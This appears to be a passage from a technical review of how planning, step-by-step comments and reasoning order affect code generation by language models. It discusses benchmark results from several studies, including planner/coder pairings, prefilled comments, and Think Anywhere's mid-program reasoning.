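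| Model | Direct | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| 7B, base | 17.7% | 34.1% |
| 14B, base | 15.9% | 44.5% |
| 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 86.6% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the comment raised the base model's score by 13.4 points and lowered the instruction-tuned model's by 15.2. Both changes had p below 0.001 under McNemar's test, which counts only the problems a model solves with one prompt but not the other. On 500 MBPP problems the changes were much smaller, +4.0 and −3.6 points, but still significant. On 381 LiveCodeBench problems they were +3.4 and −2.6, and only the gain was significant. The small changes for the two larger instruction-tuned models could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B showed no significant effect in either version.

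The base model's gain probably has little to do with reasoning. The step-by-step comment shortened its average output from 317 to 253 tokens, so the model was not using extra tokens for extra computation. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that a base model treats the comment as documentation, which often comes before working code. Other comments could do as well or better. On half of the HumanEval problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 4.9% to 15.9% with the step-by-step comment and to 22.0% with "# Use type hints throughout", which asks for notes in the code on what kind of value each variable holds.

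The instruction-tuned model did write more, 339 tokens instead of 227. Outputs were limited to 512 tokens, and the share that reached the limit without a complete program rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of those outputs passed, and the researchers estimate that the increase explains about a third of the drop in the pass rate. Even among the outputs that finished, the pass rate fell from about two thirds to just over half.

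The exact wording also made a difference for this model. On the same 82 problems, half of HumanEval, it scored 47.6% when prompted directly, 34.1% with the step-by-step comment, and 48.8% with "# Plan your solution before coding". Asking for a plan didn't lower the score as asking for step-by-step thinking did, but it gained only one problem over direct prompting.

Chain of thought had opposite effects on base and instruction-tuned models in only one model family. Instruction tuning may not be the cause, because the instruction-tuned models received their prompts in a chat format and the base models received plain text.

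### Harder problems, larger models, other languages

Plans seem to help more on hard problems. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of HumanEval problems and checked the ratings by hand. Self-planning added 6 points on the 67 easiest problems and 19 points on each of the two harder groups. Jin and colleagues' results on MHPP and the easier MBPP fit this pattern, with short plans slightly lowering the average score on MBPP. *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that asks for steps on complex problems and generates code directly for simple ones.

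A low direct score doesn't guarantee that planning will help, however. BigCodeBench had the lowest direct score in Jin and colleagues' comparison, and short plans barely helped or did harm. Its tasks depend on using libraries correctly, and a high-level plan usually leaves out the exact function calls. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-Coder scored higher on BigCodeBench and lower on MHPP when it wrote its own pseudocode, so this explanation is incomplete.

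A small model may write plans too poor to help. A 13-billion-parameter version of Codex scored 34.0% on HumanEval without a plan, 30.1% with its own plans, and 44.9% with plans from a larger version. A strong model may already find the right approach without a plan. Across Jin and colleagues' six Python benchmarks, plans that GPT-5-Mini wrote using the self-planning method raised GPT-3.5's score by an average of 9.5 points, but GPT-5's by only 1.2.

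A model can still write incorrect code from a good plan. Jin and colleagues looked at 174 cases in which a smaller and a larger model from the same family had the same structured outline but only one passed. The larger model passed in about two thirds of these cases. Most of the failures involved mistakes with data types, list positions or edge cases. In one, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used a function from Python's `math` module without importing the module.

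The effect of planning also varies by programming language, but not consistently. On HumanEval problems translated into twelve languages, self-planning raised GPT-5-Mini's score by 6.1 points on average. The average change ranged from +11.9 for Ruby to −2.9 for Go, with Python gaining 1.7. GPT-5 lost 2.0 points across the twelve languages. Jin and colleagues argue that structured steps suit statically typed languages, where each variable's type is known before the program runs. But in their tables, self-planning added 6.8 points in those languages and 5.3 in the others, and Ruby and Go are exceptions to the pattern. Codex had earlier gained 10 points in Go using its own plans.

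### Finding the program in the answer

A program can count as correct only if the testing software finds it in the model's output. This is easy when the model generates code directly, because the output is mostly code. When the model writes steps first, it may stop before writing the program, run out of tokens, or mix code with explanation.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, zero-shot chain of thought appeared to help Codex on HumanEval only when the steps and the code came from separate calls. Codex scored 48.1% when asked for code directly, 18.0% when it had to write the steps and the code in one output, and 50.6% when a second call asked for the code. The single outputs averaged only 79 tokens, against 382 for the two calls together, so many of them probably ended without a complete program.

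Researchers also differ in how they treat missing programs. Rudyk and colleagues removed 23 of their 218 tasks because at least one response was unusable, usually because it contained no code. If step-by-step prompts caused more of these failures, removing the tasks makes the prompts look better than they are. Ghoshal and colleagues counted unfinished outputs as failures. This reflects what a user with the same token limit would get, but some of those programs might have passed with a higher limit.

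Details such as the prompt and the way code is extracted can affect scores more than the plan does. Jin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 8.6% of MHPP directly and 37.1% with plans from GPT-5-Mini, a gain of 28.5 points. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on the same 210 problems, and it solved 26.2% directly. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different settings. If Jin and colleagues' direct score is low because of their prompt or the way they extracted the code, more than half of the gain they report did not come from planning.

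## Is it the act of planning that helps, or what the plan says?

The content of the plan seems to matter more than the act of planning. A small model can double its score with plans from a much stronger model, while its own plans, in the same format, barely change it. Changing one step of a correct plan is enough to remove the benefit. The act of writing still matters for some models, and two of them lose more than 13 points when told not to write their usual comments.

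### One coder, many planners

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* varied the planner and the coder independently. The planner read the task and wrote a short numbered plan, and the coder then wrote the program from the task and the plan. The planner's prompt prohibited code, pseudocode, alternative solutions and any sign of doubt or self-correction. Each planner wrote three plans per task, and every coder paired with that planner used the same three. The researchers averaged the results over all the plans, without discarding bad ones. They switched off thinking mode, in models that had one, for both planning and coding.

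The tasks were 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025 and 217 tasks from Code2Bench, a benchmark that asks for single functions and builds its tasks from recent real code. These are the pass@1 scores of one small coder, Qwen3-4B, with plans from different models:

| Planner | LiveCodeBench | Code2Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct generation) | 24.57% | 24.88% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21.52% | 17.82% |
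| Gemma-3-4B | 23.43% | 18.59% |
| Qwen3-4B itself | 24.95% | 22.58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.71% | 30.57% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.95% | 32.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.67% | 32.87% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 50.10% | 34.56% |

In every row but the first, the coder reads a plan written to the same instructions, but the scores differ by up to 29 points on LiveCodeBench. With plans from the two other small models, the coder scored lower than with no plan. So having a plan doesn't by itself explain the benefit. The paper doesn't grade the plans, so some of the difference could come from length or clarity rather than correctness. But a plan from GPT-5.6-Sol can also carry information that Qwen3-4B's weights lack, which a plan Qwen3-4B writes for itself cannot.

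Models did not write better code from their own plans than from another model's. In 27 of 44 pairings of different models, the model writing the code (the coder) did at least as well with the other model's plans as with its own. In nine of ten comparisons between models of similar strength, the same planner also gave every coder its highest score. So how well a plan works seems to depend mostly on the plan itself, and only a little on how well the two models suit each other.

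The coder still has to be able to carry out the plan. With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, Gemma-3-27B rose from 30.29% to 52.00% on LiveCodeBench, but Gemma-3-4B rose only from 18.86% to 26.10%. A strong coder can also do worse when it follows a weaker model's plans. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.29% of the problems directly, 50.86% with plans from the older Qwen3.5-27B, and 71.05% with plans from GPT-5.6-Sol.

A model can write a useful plan that it fails to implement itself, as one LiveCodeBench problem shows. Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed the problem when they wrote code without planning first. Qwen3-8B's plan was to sort the numbers and then use a formula to count how often each one is the smallest or largest in a subsequence of at most k elements. Ministral-3-8B turned this plan into a correct program, but Qwen3-8B could not. Ministral-3-8B's own plan took a different approach, and neither model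 produced a correct program from it. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Do a model's own plans help?

Thirteen models in the same experiments wrote plans for themselves. The table gives each model's direct score and the change, in points, when it worked from its own plans.

| Model | LiveCodeBench direct | Own plans | Code2Bench direct | Own plans |
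|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57% | +0.38 | 24.88% | −2.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.57% | +1.72 | 24.88% | +2.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.00% | +2.29 | 32.26% | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.43% | +4.19 | 29.49% | +1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86% | −1.72 | 21.20% | −3.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.71% | −0.57 | 28.57% | −3.38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.29% | −2.67 | 30.88% | −3.84 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23.43% | −4.00 | 24.88% | −6.45 |
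| Ministral-3-8B | 29.14% | −3.24 | 28.57% | −5.22 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.57% | −3.05 | 30.41% | −2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14% | −8.57 | 36.41% | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.71% | −3.04 | 36.41% | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71% | +1.15 | 36.87% | +4.30 |

Using their own plans lowered the scores of eight models on LiveCodeBench and nine on Code2Bench, and the average change was −1.3 points on the first and −1.5 on the second. Many of the individual changes are tiny, since one point is about two problems, and coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 losses in 26 comparisons about one time in six. However, the pattern looks more like a difference between model families than noise. Twelve of the 13 models moved in the same direction on both benchmarks. Every Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek model scored lower on both, and every Qwen3 model except the smallest scored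 higher on both.

Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, got a similar result on harder problems. They tested 19 models on 83 contest problems, to be solved in C++. The plans were editorials, which contest organisers publish to describe the algorithm and explain why it works. Average pass@1 was 23.2% with no editorial, 23.1% when each model first wrote its own, and 37.7% when it was given one by the problem's setter or tester. All 19 models scored higher with the expert's editorial, while with their own, eight scored higher, ten scored lower and one stayed the same.

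DeepSeek-R1 was the one large exception to the average. Its score rose from 28.9% to 45.8% with its own editorials, slightly above its 43.4% with the experts'. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before every answer, so writing an editorial first gave it a second round of reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because other reasoning models lost points in the same test, including OpenAI's o3 (−6.0) and GPT-OSS-120B (−9.6).

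### Could the direct answers already contain reasoning?

A comparison with direct generation is fair only if the direct answers contain no reasoning before the code. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, the coding model could write up to 8,192 tokens, and the testing software took the last code block in the output. The paper doesn't include the coding prompt or mention any ban on text before the code. A model could therefore have worked through the problem in its visible answer, even with its thinking mode off.

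Qwen3 models also reason in their visible answers to mathematics and science questions when thinking is switched off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models and used another model to judge the answers. The judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. The prompt may be partly responsible, since the one example printed in the paper asks the model to reason step by step. But Qwen3-8B wrote words such as "wait" or "hmm" hundreds of times on these questions, while the older Qwen2.5-7B, which has no thinking mode, never did. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B's answers were also more than twice as long as Qwen2.5-7B's. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the switched-off setting in released models of this kind as "a softened form of thinking".

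If the same happens with code, the table of models' own plans compares a short plan with whatever reasoning the model does unasked. The planning prompt forbade exploration and limited the plan to 2,048 tokens, so a model could settle on a bad approach that it would have dropped if it had reasoned freely. This might explain DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's loss of 8.57 points. The table would then be good evidence that a terse plan adds little to what these models already do, but weak evidence about thinking before coding in general. The comparison between planners doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use the direct scores.

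### Changing what the comments say

A stronger model's plan differs from a weaker model's in many ways at once. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited the text and held the rest fixed to find out which differences matter. They used prefilling, placing text at the start of a model's output so that the model continues as if it had written that text itself.

Three strong models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Grok-4.1-Fast) solved LiveCodeBench problems and began each program with 5 to 15 lines of comments. These lines covered the approach, the key observations, edge cases and running time. The researchers threw away the code and prefilled the comments into the output of four weaker models: Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B, CodeGeeX4-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. The weaker model then wrote the program. That makes twelve pairs of models, and these are the average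 changes in pass@1 on problems the strong model had solved:

| Comments at the top of the program | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Describing the correct solution | +17.2 |
| The same lines in random order | +11.7 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 |
| Written for a different problem | −20.8 |

These changes are relative to the weaker model's score when it received the same request for opening comments and wrote them itself. Comments preceded the code in both cases, so the 17.2 points measure how much more the stronger model's comments helped than the weaker model's own.

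The comments can be close to a complete solution. In one problem, someone typing a word may have held one key down for too long, and the task is to count the different words they could have meant. For "aabbb", the answer is four: "aabbb", "abbb", "aabb" and "aab". Gemini's comments gave the formula, which is one plus the sum, over runs of repeated letters, of the run's length minus one. Without the comments, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs, which gives six here because it also counts words that would require both keys to have been held too long. With them, it wrote the sum and passed. The gain from comments like these therefore partly measures how well a model can turn a solved problem into Python.

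Filler such as dots helped some models on short-answer tasks, but here random text before the code did a lot of damage. However, random text in the model's own comments is less neutral than a row of dots. It may confuse the model about what it is writing, and that harm could hide a small benefit from the extra tokens.

Comments written for another problem hurt results even more than random text did. Across all the paired results, 946 programs passed only with random text in front and 650 passed only with the wrong problem's comments. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that models follow the comments they are given. The harm was greatest on easy problems, which the models could often have solved without help.

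The shuffled comment lines kept 68% of the gain. If each comment depended on the one before it, like steps in a calculation, shuffling should have ruined them. They seem to work more like separate hints, any of which can influence the program. But shuffling may not have fully removed the order, because some comment blocks number their steps, as Gemini's did for the typing problem, and a model can recover the order from the numbers.

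The researchers also had a model rewrite the correct comments in four ways and tested each version on Qwen3-8B and Seed-Coder-8B. Rewording the comments or giving them a hesitant tone made no clear difference. Shortening them to about half their length helped one model slightly and made no clear difference to the other. Replacing specific statements with vague but accurate ones, such as a general category in place of the algorithm's name, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.0 points and Seed-Coder-8B's by 5.3.

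On problems the strong model got wrong, its comments made no significant difference to any of the weaker models. This is weak evidence that bad plans are harmless, because the weaker models solved hardly any of those problems anyway (Qwen3-8B solved about 3%), as Pan and colleagues note. Over all the problems, whether or not the strong model had solved them, the average gain from the strong models' comments was 14.0 points.

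The main test was repeated on RepoClassBench, in which a model writes a whole class inside a real code repository. The program has to compile there and pass the repository's own tests. On the Java tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved, its comments turned 41 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, a net gain of 8.7 points averaged over the four weaker models. Comments for a different task turned 18 failures into passes and 65 passes into failures. When the two kinds of comment were compared on the same tasks, the correct ones did better in 75 cases and worse in 9 in Java, and better in 20 and worse in 2 in C#. These counts combine all four models. Only one of the 24 separate comparisons with the baseline was significant, which is unsurprising with 130 Java tasks and 61 in C#. The effect is in the same direction as on the contest problems, but its size is uncertain.

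### Following a plan that is wrong

In the cleanest test in their paper, Pan and colleagues took Gemini's correct comments and had a model make them wrong in one place, either by swapping the algorithm for one that fails or by reversing a key condition. This changed an average of 2.3 of about 10 lines and left the length and confident tone the same. The problems also stayed the same, which avoids the difficulty with comments from failed solutions.

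That one change removed the gain for all four models. Qwen3-8B passed 70.8% of the problems with the correct comments and 48.2% with the altered ones, against a baseline of 53.6%. The other three fell to within 3 points of their baselines. So the models did not repair the faulty step often enough to benefit clearly from the lines that were still right.

A study of program repair suggests that recognising a wrong step may not be enough to keep a model from following it. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 Python programs with bugs, each with an instruction on what to fix. One version of the instruction identified the real cause, and the other confidently attributed the bug to code that wasn't responsible. In one program, a function that should have ended by returning "true" returned nothing. When the instruction identified this bug, Qwen3-Coder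 fixed the program and it passed all 24 tests. When the instruction said the fault lay in how a different function read its grid, the model rewrote the shape detection, and all 24 tests ended in errors.

The researchers then showed each model the wrong instructions separately and asked whether these identified the real cause. The models mostly said no, yet they fixed far fewer programs with those instructions than with the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 90% of the programs with correct instructions and 60% with wrong ones. It fixed 175 programs only with the correct instructions and 13 only with the wrong ones. GPT-5.3 Codex had the smallest drop, from 96% to 85%.

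The correct instruction gives away the fix, so part of that gap comes from its help rather than from harm done by the wrong instruction. Only the three open models, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did worse with wrong instructions than with none. The instructions also came from the user, and developers train models to do what users ask, so a model might treat a plan in its own output differently. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so the result doesn't settle how a model responds when someone injects a flaw into its long reasoning trace. Still, a model that can spot a bad plan when asked won't necessarily do so while writing code, which is a reason to check the plan in a separate step.

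### Can a prompt get the same comments from the model itself?

If correct comments add 17 points, asking the weaker model for better comments might help. Pan and colleagues tried ten prompts on 14 models, including the four weaker ones. The baseline prompt didn't mention comments. Three others specified how many comments to write (none, few or many), three specified what to explain (what the code does, why, or both), and three specified the format. One of the format prompts repeated the request that had produced the strong models' useful comments.

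The models largely followed the instructions about comments. Comments took up 23% of their code tokens on average with the baseline prompt, 6% when the prompt forbade comments, and over half with several of the prompts that encouraged them. Of 126 score comparisons with the baseline, 38 were significant, with 14 gains and 24 losses. The only significant gain among the four weaker models was Qwen3-8B's improvement of 4.4 points when the prompt asked for detailed comments before each major block. That is 24% of the 18.1 points it gained on average from the strong models' correct comments.

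The prompt that asked for 5 to 15 opening comment lines is the closest to asking for a plan. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 6.2 points and significantly lowered the scores of five models, with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini each losing more than 13 points. The other eight showed no clear change. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was one of the five, although its comments had helped all four weaker models. The prompt also told the models to output only a single code block, which may explain some of the losses if it stopped a model from reasoning in ordinary text first.

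The researchers then tried stronger requests for a plan on two models that seemed likely to benefit, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B. One version asked for a full plan as comments, followed by the code. The plan had to include the core difficulty, a justified choice of algorithm, numbered steps and edge cases. The other version used two calls, the first for the plan alone and the second for the code. Across the two models and two versions, the changes were +1.6, +1.9, −0.6 and +0.9 points, none of them significant. These results are consistent with a gain of a point or two, but not with one close to 17.

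The best evidence that the act of writing matters comes from the prompt that forbade comments. Under it, Gemma-4-E4B lost 14.5 points, GPT-5.4-Nano lost 13.6, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 6 to 7. The three models that lost the most all tend to open their programs with a block of comments when comments are allowed, and comments make up 59% of Gemma's code tokens. These models may do part of their problem-solving in the comments, so a ban would prevent it. Length alone doesn't explain the losses, because Mistral-Small wrote 43% fewer tokens under the same ban with no significant loss.

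A model's own comments can therefore be useful even when asking for more doesn't help, because the models that need to write something before the code often do so already. The amount of commenting also doesn't predict how good a model is. Among 88 models tested on LiveCodeBench, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 81.0% with comments making up 0.1% of its output tokens, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 81.5% with comments making up 71.4%.

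### How often does a plan have to be right?

Since a correct plan helps and a wrong one can hurt, whether planning pays depends on how often the plan is right. Let a be the pass rate with a correct plan, b the pass rate with a wrong plan, and d the pass rate without the plan. If a plan is right with probability q, the expected pass rate with planning is qa + (1 − q)b. Planning pays when

qa + (1 − q)b > d, which is the same as q > (d − b) / (a − b),

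as long as a is larger than b. For Qwen3-8B, the experiment with one altered step gives a = 70.8, b = 48.2 and d = 53.6. The threshold is 5.4 / 22.6, or about 0.24, so a plan that is right one time in four would already be worth having. These are the figures for all four models:

| Model | No borrowed comments (d) | Correct (a) | One step wrong (b) | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% | 0.24 |
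| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% | 0.12 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% | 0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% | 0 |

For the last two models, b is slightly above d, so by the formula planning is better even if every plan is wrong. But these plans were only mildly wrong. Each was a correct plan with about a quarter of its lines changed, and the remaining lines could still help. A plan that is wrong from the start would probably do worse. In an extreme case, Qwen3-8B passed only 19.6% of these problems when given Gemini's comments for a different problem. Using that figure for b raises the model's threshold from 0.24 to 0.66.

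The value of d also needs care because it is the score when the model writes its own opening comments, rather than the score when no comments are requested. For Qwen3-8B, the two scores differed by 2.2 points over all of LiveCodeBench. If the difference were the same on these problems, the threshold against direct generation would be about 0.14.

Two larger limits are that the plans came from another model and that the test used only the 757 of 1,055 problems that model had solved. A weak model would rarely pass the remaining problems with any plan, so both the gains and the losses would be smaller there.

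More seriously, the formula treats a correct plan as equally likely on every problem. That is a poor description of a model's own plans, which tend to be right on the problems it could have solved anyway. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, with these invented pass rates:

| | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| With a correct plan | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
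| With a wrong plan | 80% | 15% | 47.5% |
| Share of own plans that are right | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The formula gives a break-even point of 0.30 when applied to the averages. The model's plans are right 40% of the time, so planning should raise the score from 55% to 57.5%. But when the two groups are calculated separately, the pass rate with planning is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5% on easy problems and 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5% on hard ones. The average is 54.5%, slightly below the 55% without planning, because the model writes most of its correct plans for easy problems, where they add 5 points, and rarely writes them for hard ones, where they would add 30.

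This would explain why the same models gain a lot from borrowed plans but little from their own. Pan and colleagues' results by difficulty partly fit this explanation. For Qwen3-8B, Gemini's correct comments added 24 points on medium problems and only 12 on easy ones, while comments for the wrong problem lowered its score by 52 points on easy problems and 24 on medium ones. But correct comments added only 14 points on hard problems, where the model may fail to write the program even when given the method.

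A direct way to measure this is to grade each model's own plans and compare the results with direct generation on the same problems. Hadhoud and colleagues did the grading on a small scale, having an expert contest programmer grade 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for the 11 problems of one contest. Fifteen editorials described a correct algorithm, and 12 of those led to an accepted program, while none of the seven incorrect ones did. So q is about 0.68, a is 80% and b is zero. This doesn't show that the wrong editorials caused the failures, since a model that can't find the algorithm for an editorial would probably not find it while writing code either. Over all 83 problems, DeepSeek-R1 gained 16.9 points from its own editorials and GPT-5 gained 1.2.

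## Must the reasoning come before the code?

Text can influence a line of code only if the model writes it before that line, but it doesn't have to come before the whole program. When developers train a model on programs with explanations, the explanations may help more if they come after the program than before it. The evidence for both points comes from small models.

### Training on the code first

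Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. When the examples include reasoning, it usually comes after the task and before the program. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this order in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, using a synthetic dataset that separates the reasoning from the program. They found that training with the reasoning first did not significantly improve the code. Training models to write the code first and then explain it gave a relative improvement of 9.86% over the usual order, which would be a gain of about 5 points for a model that solves 50% of problems.

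This is surprising because a code-first model writes the program before it starts the explanation, so a user could stop the model at the end of the program and get the same code. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to answer before giving their steps, accuracy stayed near the baseline, as one would expect.

In theory the order shouldn't matter in training either. The probability of a program together with its explanation is the same whichever comes first:

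p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) = p(y | x) × p(z | x, y)

A model that had learned the training data perfectly would therefore write the same programs equally often in both orders. Any difference must come from one order being easier for a real model to learn or compute.

Training on an explanation that comes after the code can still affect how the model writes code, because the same weights produce both. Suppose the dictionary solution to the two-number problem is followed by "The lookup comes before the store, so a number can't be paired with itself." The model has to use its internal representation of the code to predict that sentence. Training adjusts the weights that compute this representation, and the model uses the same weights when it writes its next program.

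An older experiment on question answering supports this account. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on multiple-choice commonsense questions. A larger model had written a justification for each correct answer. These are average accuracies over the three models and three sets of questions:

| Training examples | Accuracy |
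|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Justification, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then justification | 73.2% |
| Justification with its words shuffled, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then justification with its words shuffled | 72.0% |

Putting the justification last was best for every model on every set of questions. Shuffling its words hardly affected accuracy in that position, so the models may have been learning which words connect a question to its answer, but they weren't learning to follow an argument. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and even its shuffled justification contains "strength" and "throw". When the researchers kept only the words estimated mathematically to matter most to the answer, accuracy was as good as with the full text. Putting shuffled text before the answer badly hurt accuracy, because the model learned to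 write scrambled text and had to answer after it.

The answers in this experiment were single letters, while a program contains hundreds of tokens and many intermediate steps of its own. Showing that Liu, Li and colleagues' gain has the same cause would require the same shuffling test on code.

Asking for an explanation might also have its own effect on the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the model to answer immediately and then justify its answer. The justification comes too late to change the answer, but the instruction to justify comes before the answer and can affect it.

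Developers may have reasons other than accuracy to put the reasoning first. *BashCoder-R1* (2026) trains a model to write a plan and then a Bash script (a program of operating-system commands), strictly in that order, so that people can use the reasoning to audit the script. An explanation written after the code may describe it accurately, but it can't have guided the model in writing it. A plan written first could have, though this isn't guaranteed.

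### Pausing in the middle of a program

In a method called Think Anywhere, the model reasons before the program and again inside it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, argue that some problems become visible only once the code is partly written, and that reasoning up front can't target the lines that need it. Their model can pause at any token, even in the middle of an expression. An invented example, with the pause between angled marks, would be:

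```python
if target - x in «the numbers already passed, not the whole list» seen:
```

Software deletes the pauses before it runs the program. A comment could say the same thing, but not in the middle of a line.

With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B paused less than once per program on average, and its scores fell. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on about 5,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They included some examples with wrong code because earlier work had found that models also learn from incorrect solutions.

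They then used reinforcement learning on 14,000 programming problems. A program earned 0.9 for passing all its tests, and 0.1 for having opening reasoning and at least one pause. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and training made it more likely to produce the text of those that scored above the group's average, including the pauses and their positions. The model therefore learned where to pause from which programs passed, without anyone labelling the places. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses a fixed rule instead. Before each new line of code, software measures the entropy of the model's predictions and triggers extra reasoning if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

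These are the pass@1 scores of the 7-billion-parameter model. The reasoning-first version was trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but did all its reasoning before writing the code.

| Benchmark | No extra training | Reasoning first | Think Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 50.6% | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.3% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
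| MBPP | 70.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Average | 61.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement over the original model, 7.4 of 9.3 points, also came with reasoning first, and the pauses added the other 1.9. On HumanEval the advantage was about five problems. Think Anywhere was also ahead by 2.6 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 1.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the advantage is probably not just noise.

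However, Think Anywhere may owe its lead to the 5,000 examples from Gemini, a stronger model, rather than to its pauses. Without those examples, it scored only 63.4% on LeetCode, below the reasoning-first model, and the paper doesn't describe giving the reasoning-first model any. Think Anywhere's large lead in mathematics is also hard to explain by pauses at difficult lines of code. Although both models had trained only on code, Think Anywhere solved 17.3% of problems on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and the reasoning-first model solved 6.0%.

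Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the effect on LeetCode. The model scored 66.6% when it reasoned only in pauses and 67.3% when it reasoned only before the program. They conclude that the gains come mainly from the pauses, but this model did about equally well with either kind of reasoning and slightly better with both. Replacing the words in the pauses with meaningless padding lowered the score from 69.4% to 67.6%, so the content of the pauses added about 2 points.

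### Does the model pause where the code is hard?

To test whether the pauses fall at difficult places, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues blocked them and measured entropy over the next ten tokens. Entropy was mostly higher without the pauses, which they take as a sign that the model pauses where it expects to be uncertain. But if the model states what comes next during a pause, that would lower the entropy even on an easy line. A better test would compare places where the model paused with places where it didn't.

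The placement of the pauses looks partly habitual. The model paused about 11 times per LeetCode program, most often in assignments, where it tended to pause right after the equals sign. A variant with a dedicated token for starting a pause did so in more varied and suitable places, but its average score was 70.0%, compared with 70.3% for the standard version. If the gain came from precise placement, this variant should have scored higher.

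The paper also reports that Think Anywhere needs fewer tokens because it shortens the opening reasoning. For LeetCode, it lists 283 tokens of opening reasoning plus 22.9 tokens of pauses, compared with 441 for the reasoning-first model. But 22.9 appears to be the length of a single pause. If it were the total for all 11 pauses, each would be about two tokens long, too short for any reasoning. Counting every pause brings the total to about 541 tokens, more than the reasoning-first model used. The same correction removes the saving on HumanEval and leaves a small one on MBPP.

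### What could explain these results?

Explanations may help simply because they are extra training material. That fits the gain from putting them after the code, and it would mean the model doesn't need to write them when it is in use.

Reasoning first could also make the code worse by committing the model to a poor plan. Small models often write bad plans, and in the prefilling experiments one wrong step was enough to cancel a plan's benefit. A model that writes code first has no written plan to follow, but its first lines of code also commit it to an approach.

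Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that some difficulties appear only at particular lines. In the two-number problem, a plan to use a dictionary doesn't specify whether to store a number before or after looking up its partner. The model has to choose the order when it writes those lines, and pausing to reason there could help.

All three could be true at once. To separate them, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on the same problems and programs and make these comparisons:

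| Comparison | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Training on programs followed by explanations, against programs alone | Extra training material: the explanations improve the programs even if the model stops after the code |
| A reasoning-first model that writes its plan, against the same model made to start with the code | Poor plans: skipping the plan raises the score, mainly on problems where the plan was wrong |
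| Pauses where the model chooses, against equally many pauses of the same length at random places | Difficulty at particular lines: the chosen places give a higher score |

The first comparison needs a control for the amount of text, such as explanations that belong to other programs. A training method from *Post-Reasoning* could make the comparison stricter. It shows the model the answer but trains it only to predict the justification. If the model's programs improved, the explanations must have caused the improvement, because the model never practised writing the programs. For the second comparison, the training data should include some examples without a plan, so that starting with the code isn't unfamiliar. For the third, one copy of the model should train with random pauses so that it isn't at a disadvantage for lack of practice.

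### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

The benefit of putting explanations after the code probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests. In fine-tuning, the model learns from every word of the explanation. In reinforcement learning, the reward is already fixed when the program ends, so every explanation that could follow a given program earns the same. Training can't make all of them more likely at once, since their probabilities must add up to 1. On average the changes cancel:

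Σ p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z | x, y) = ∇ Σ p(z | x, y) = ∇ 1 = 0

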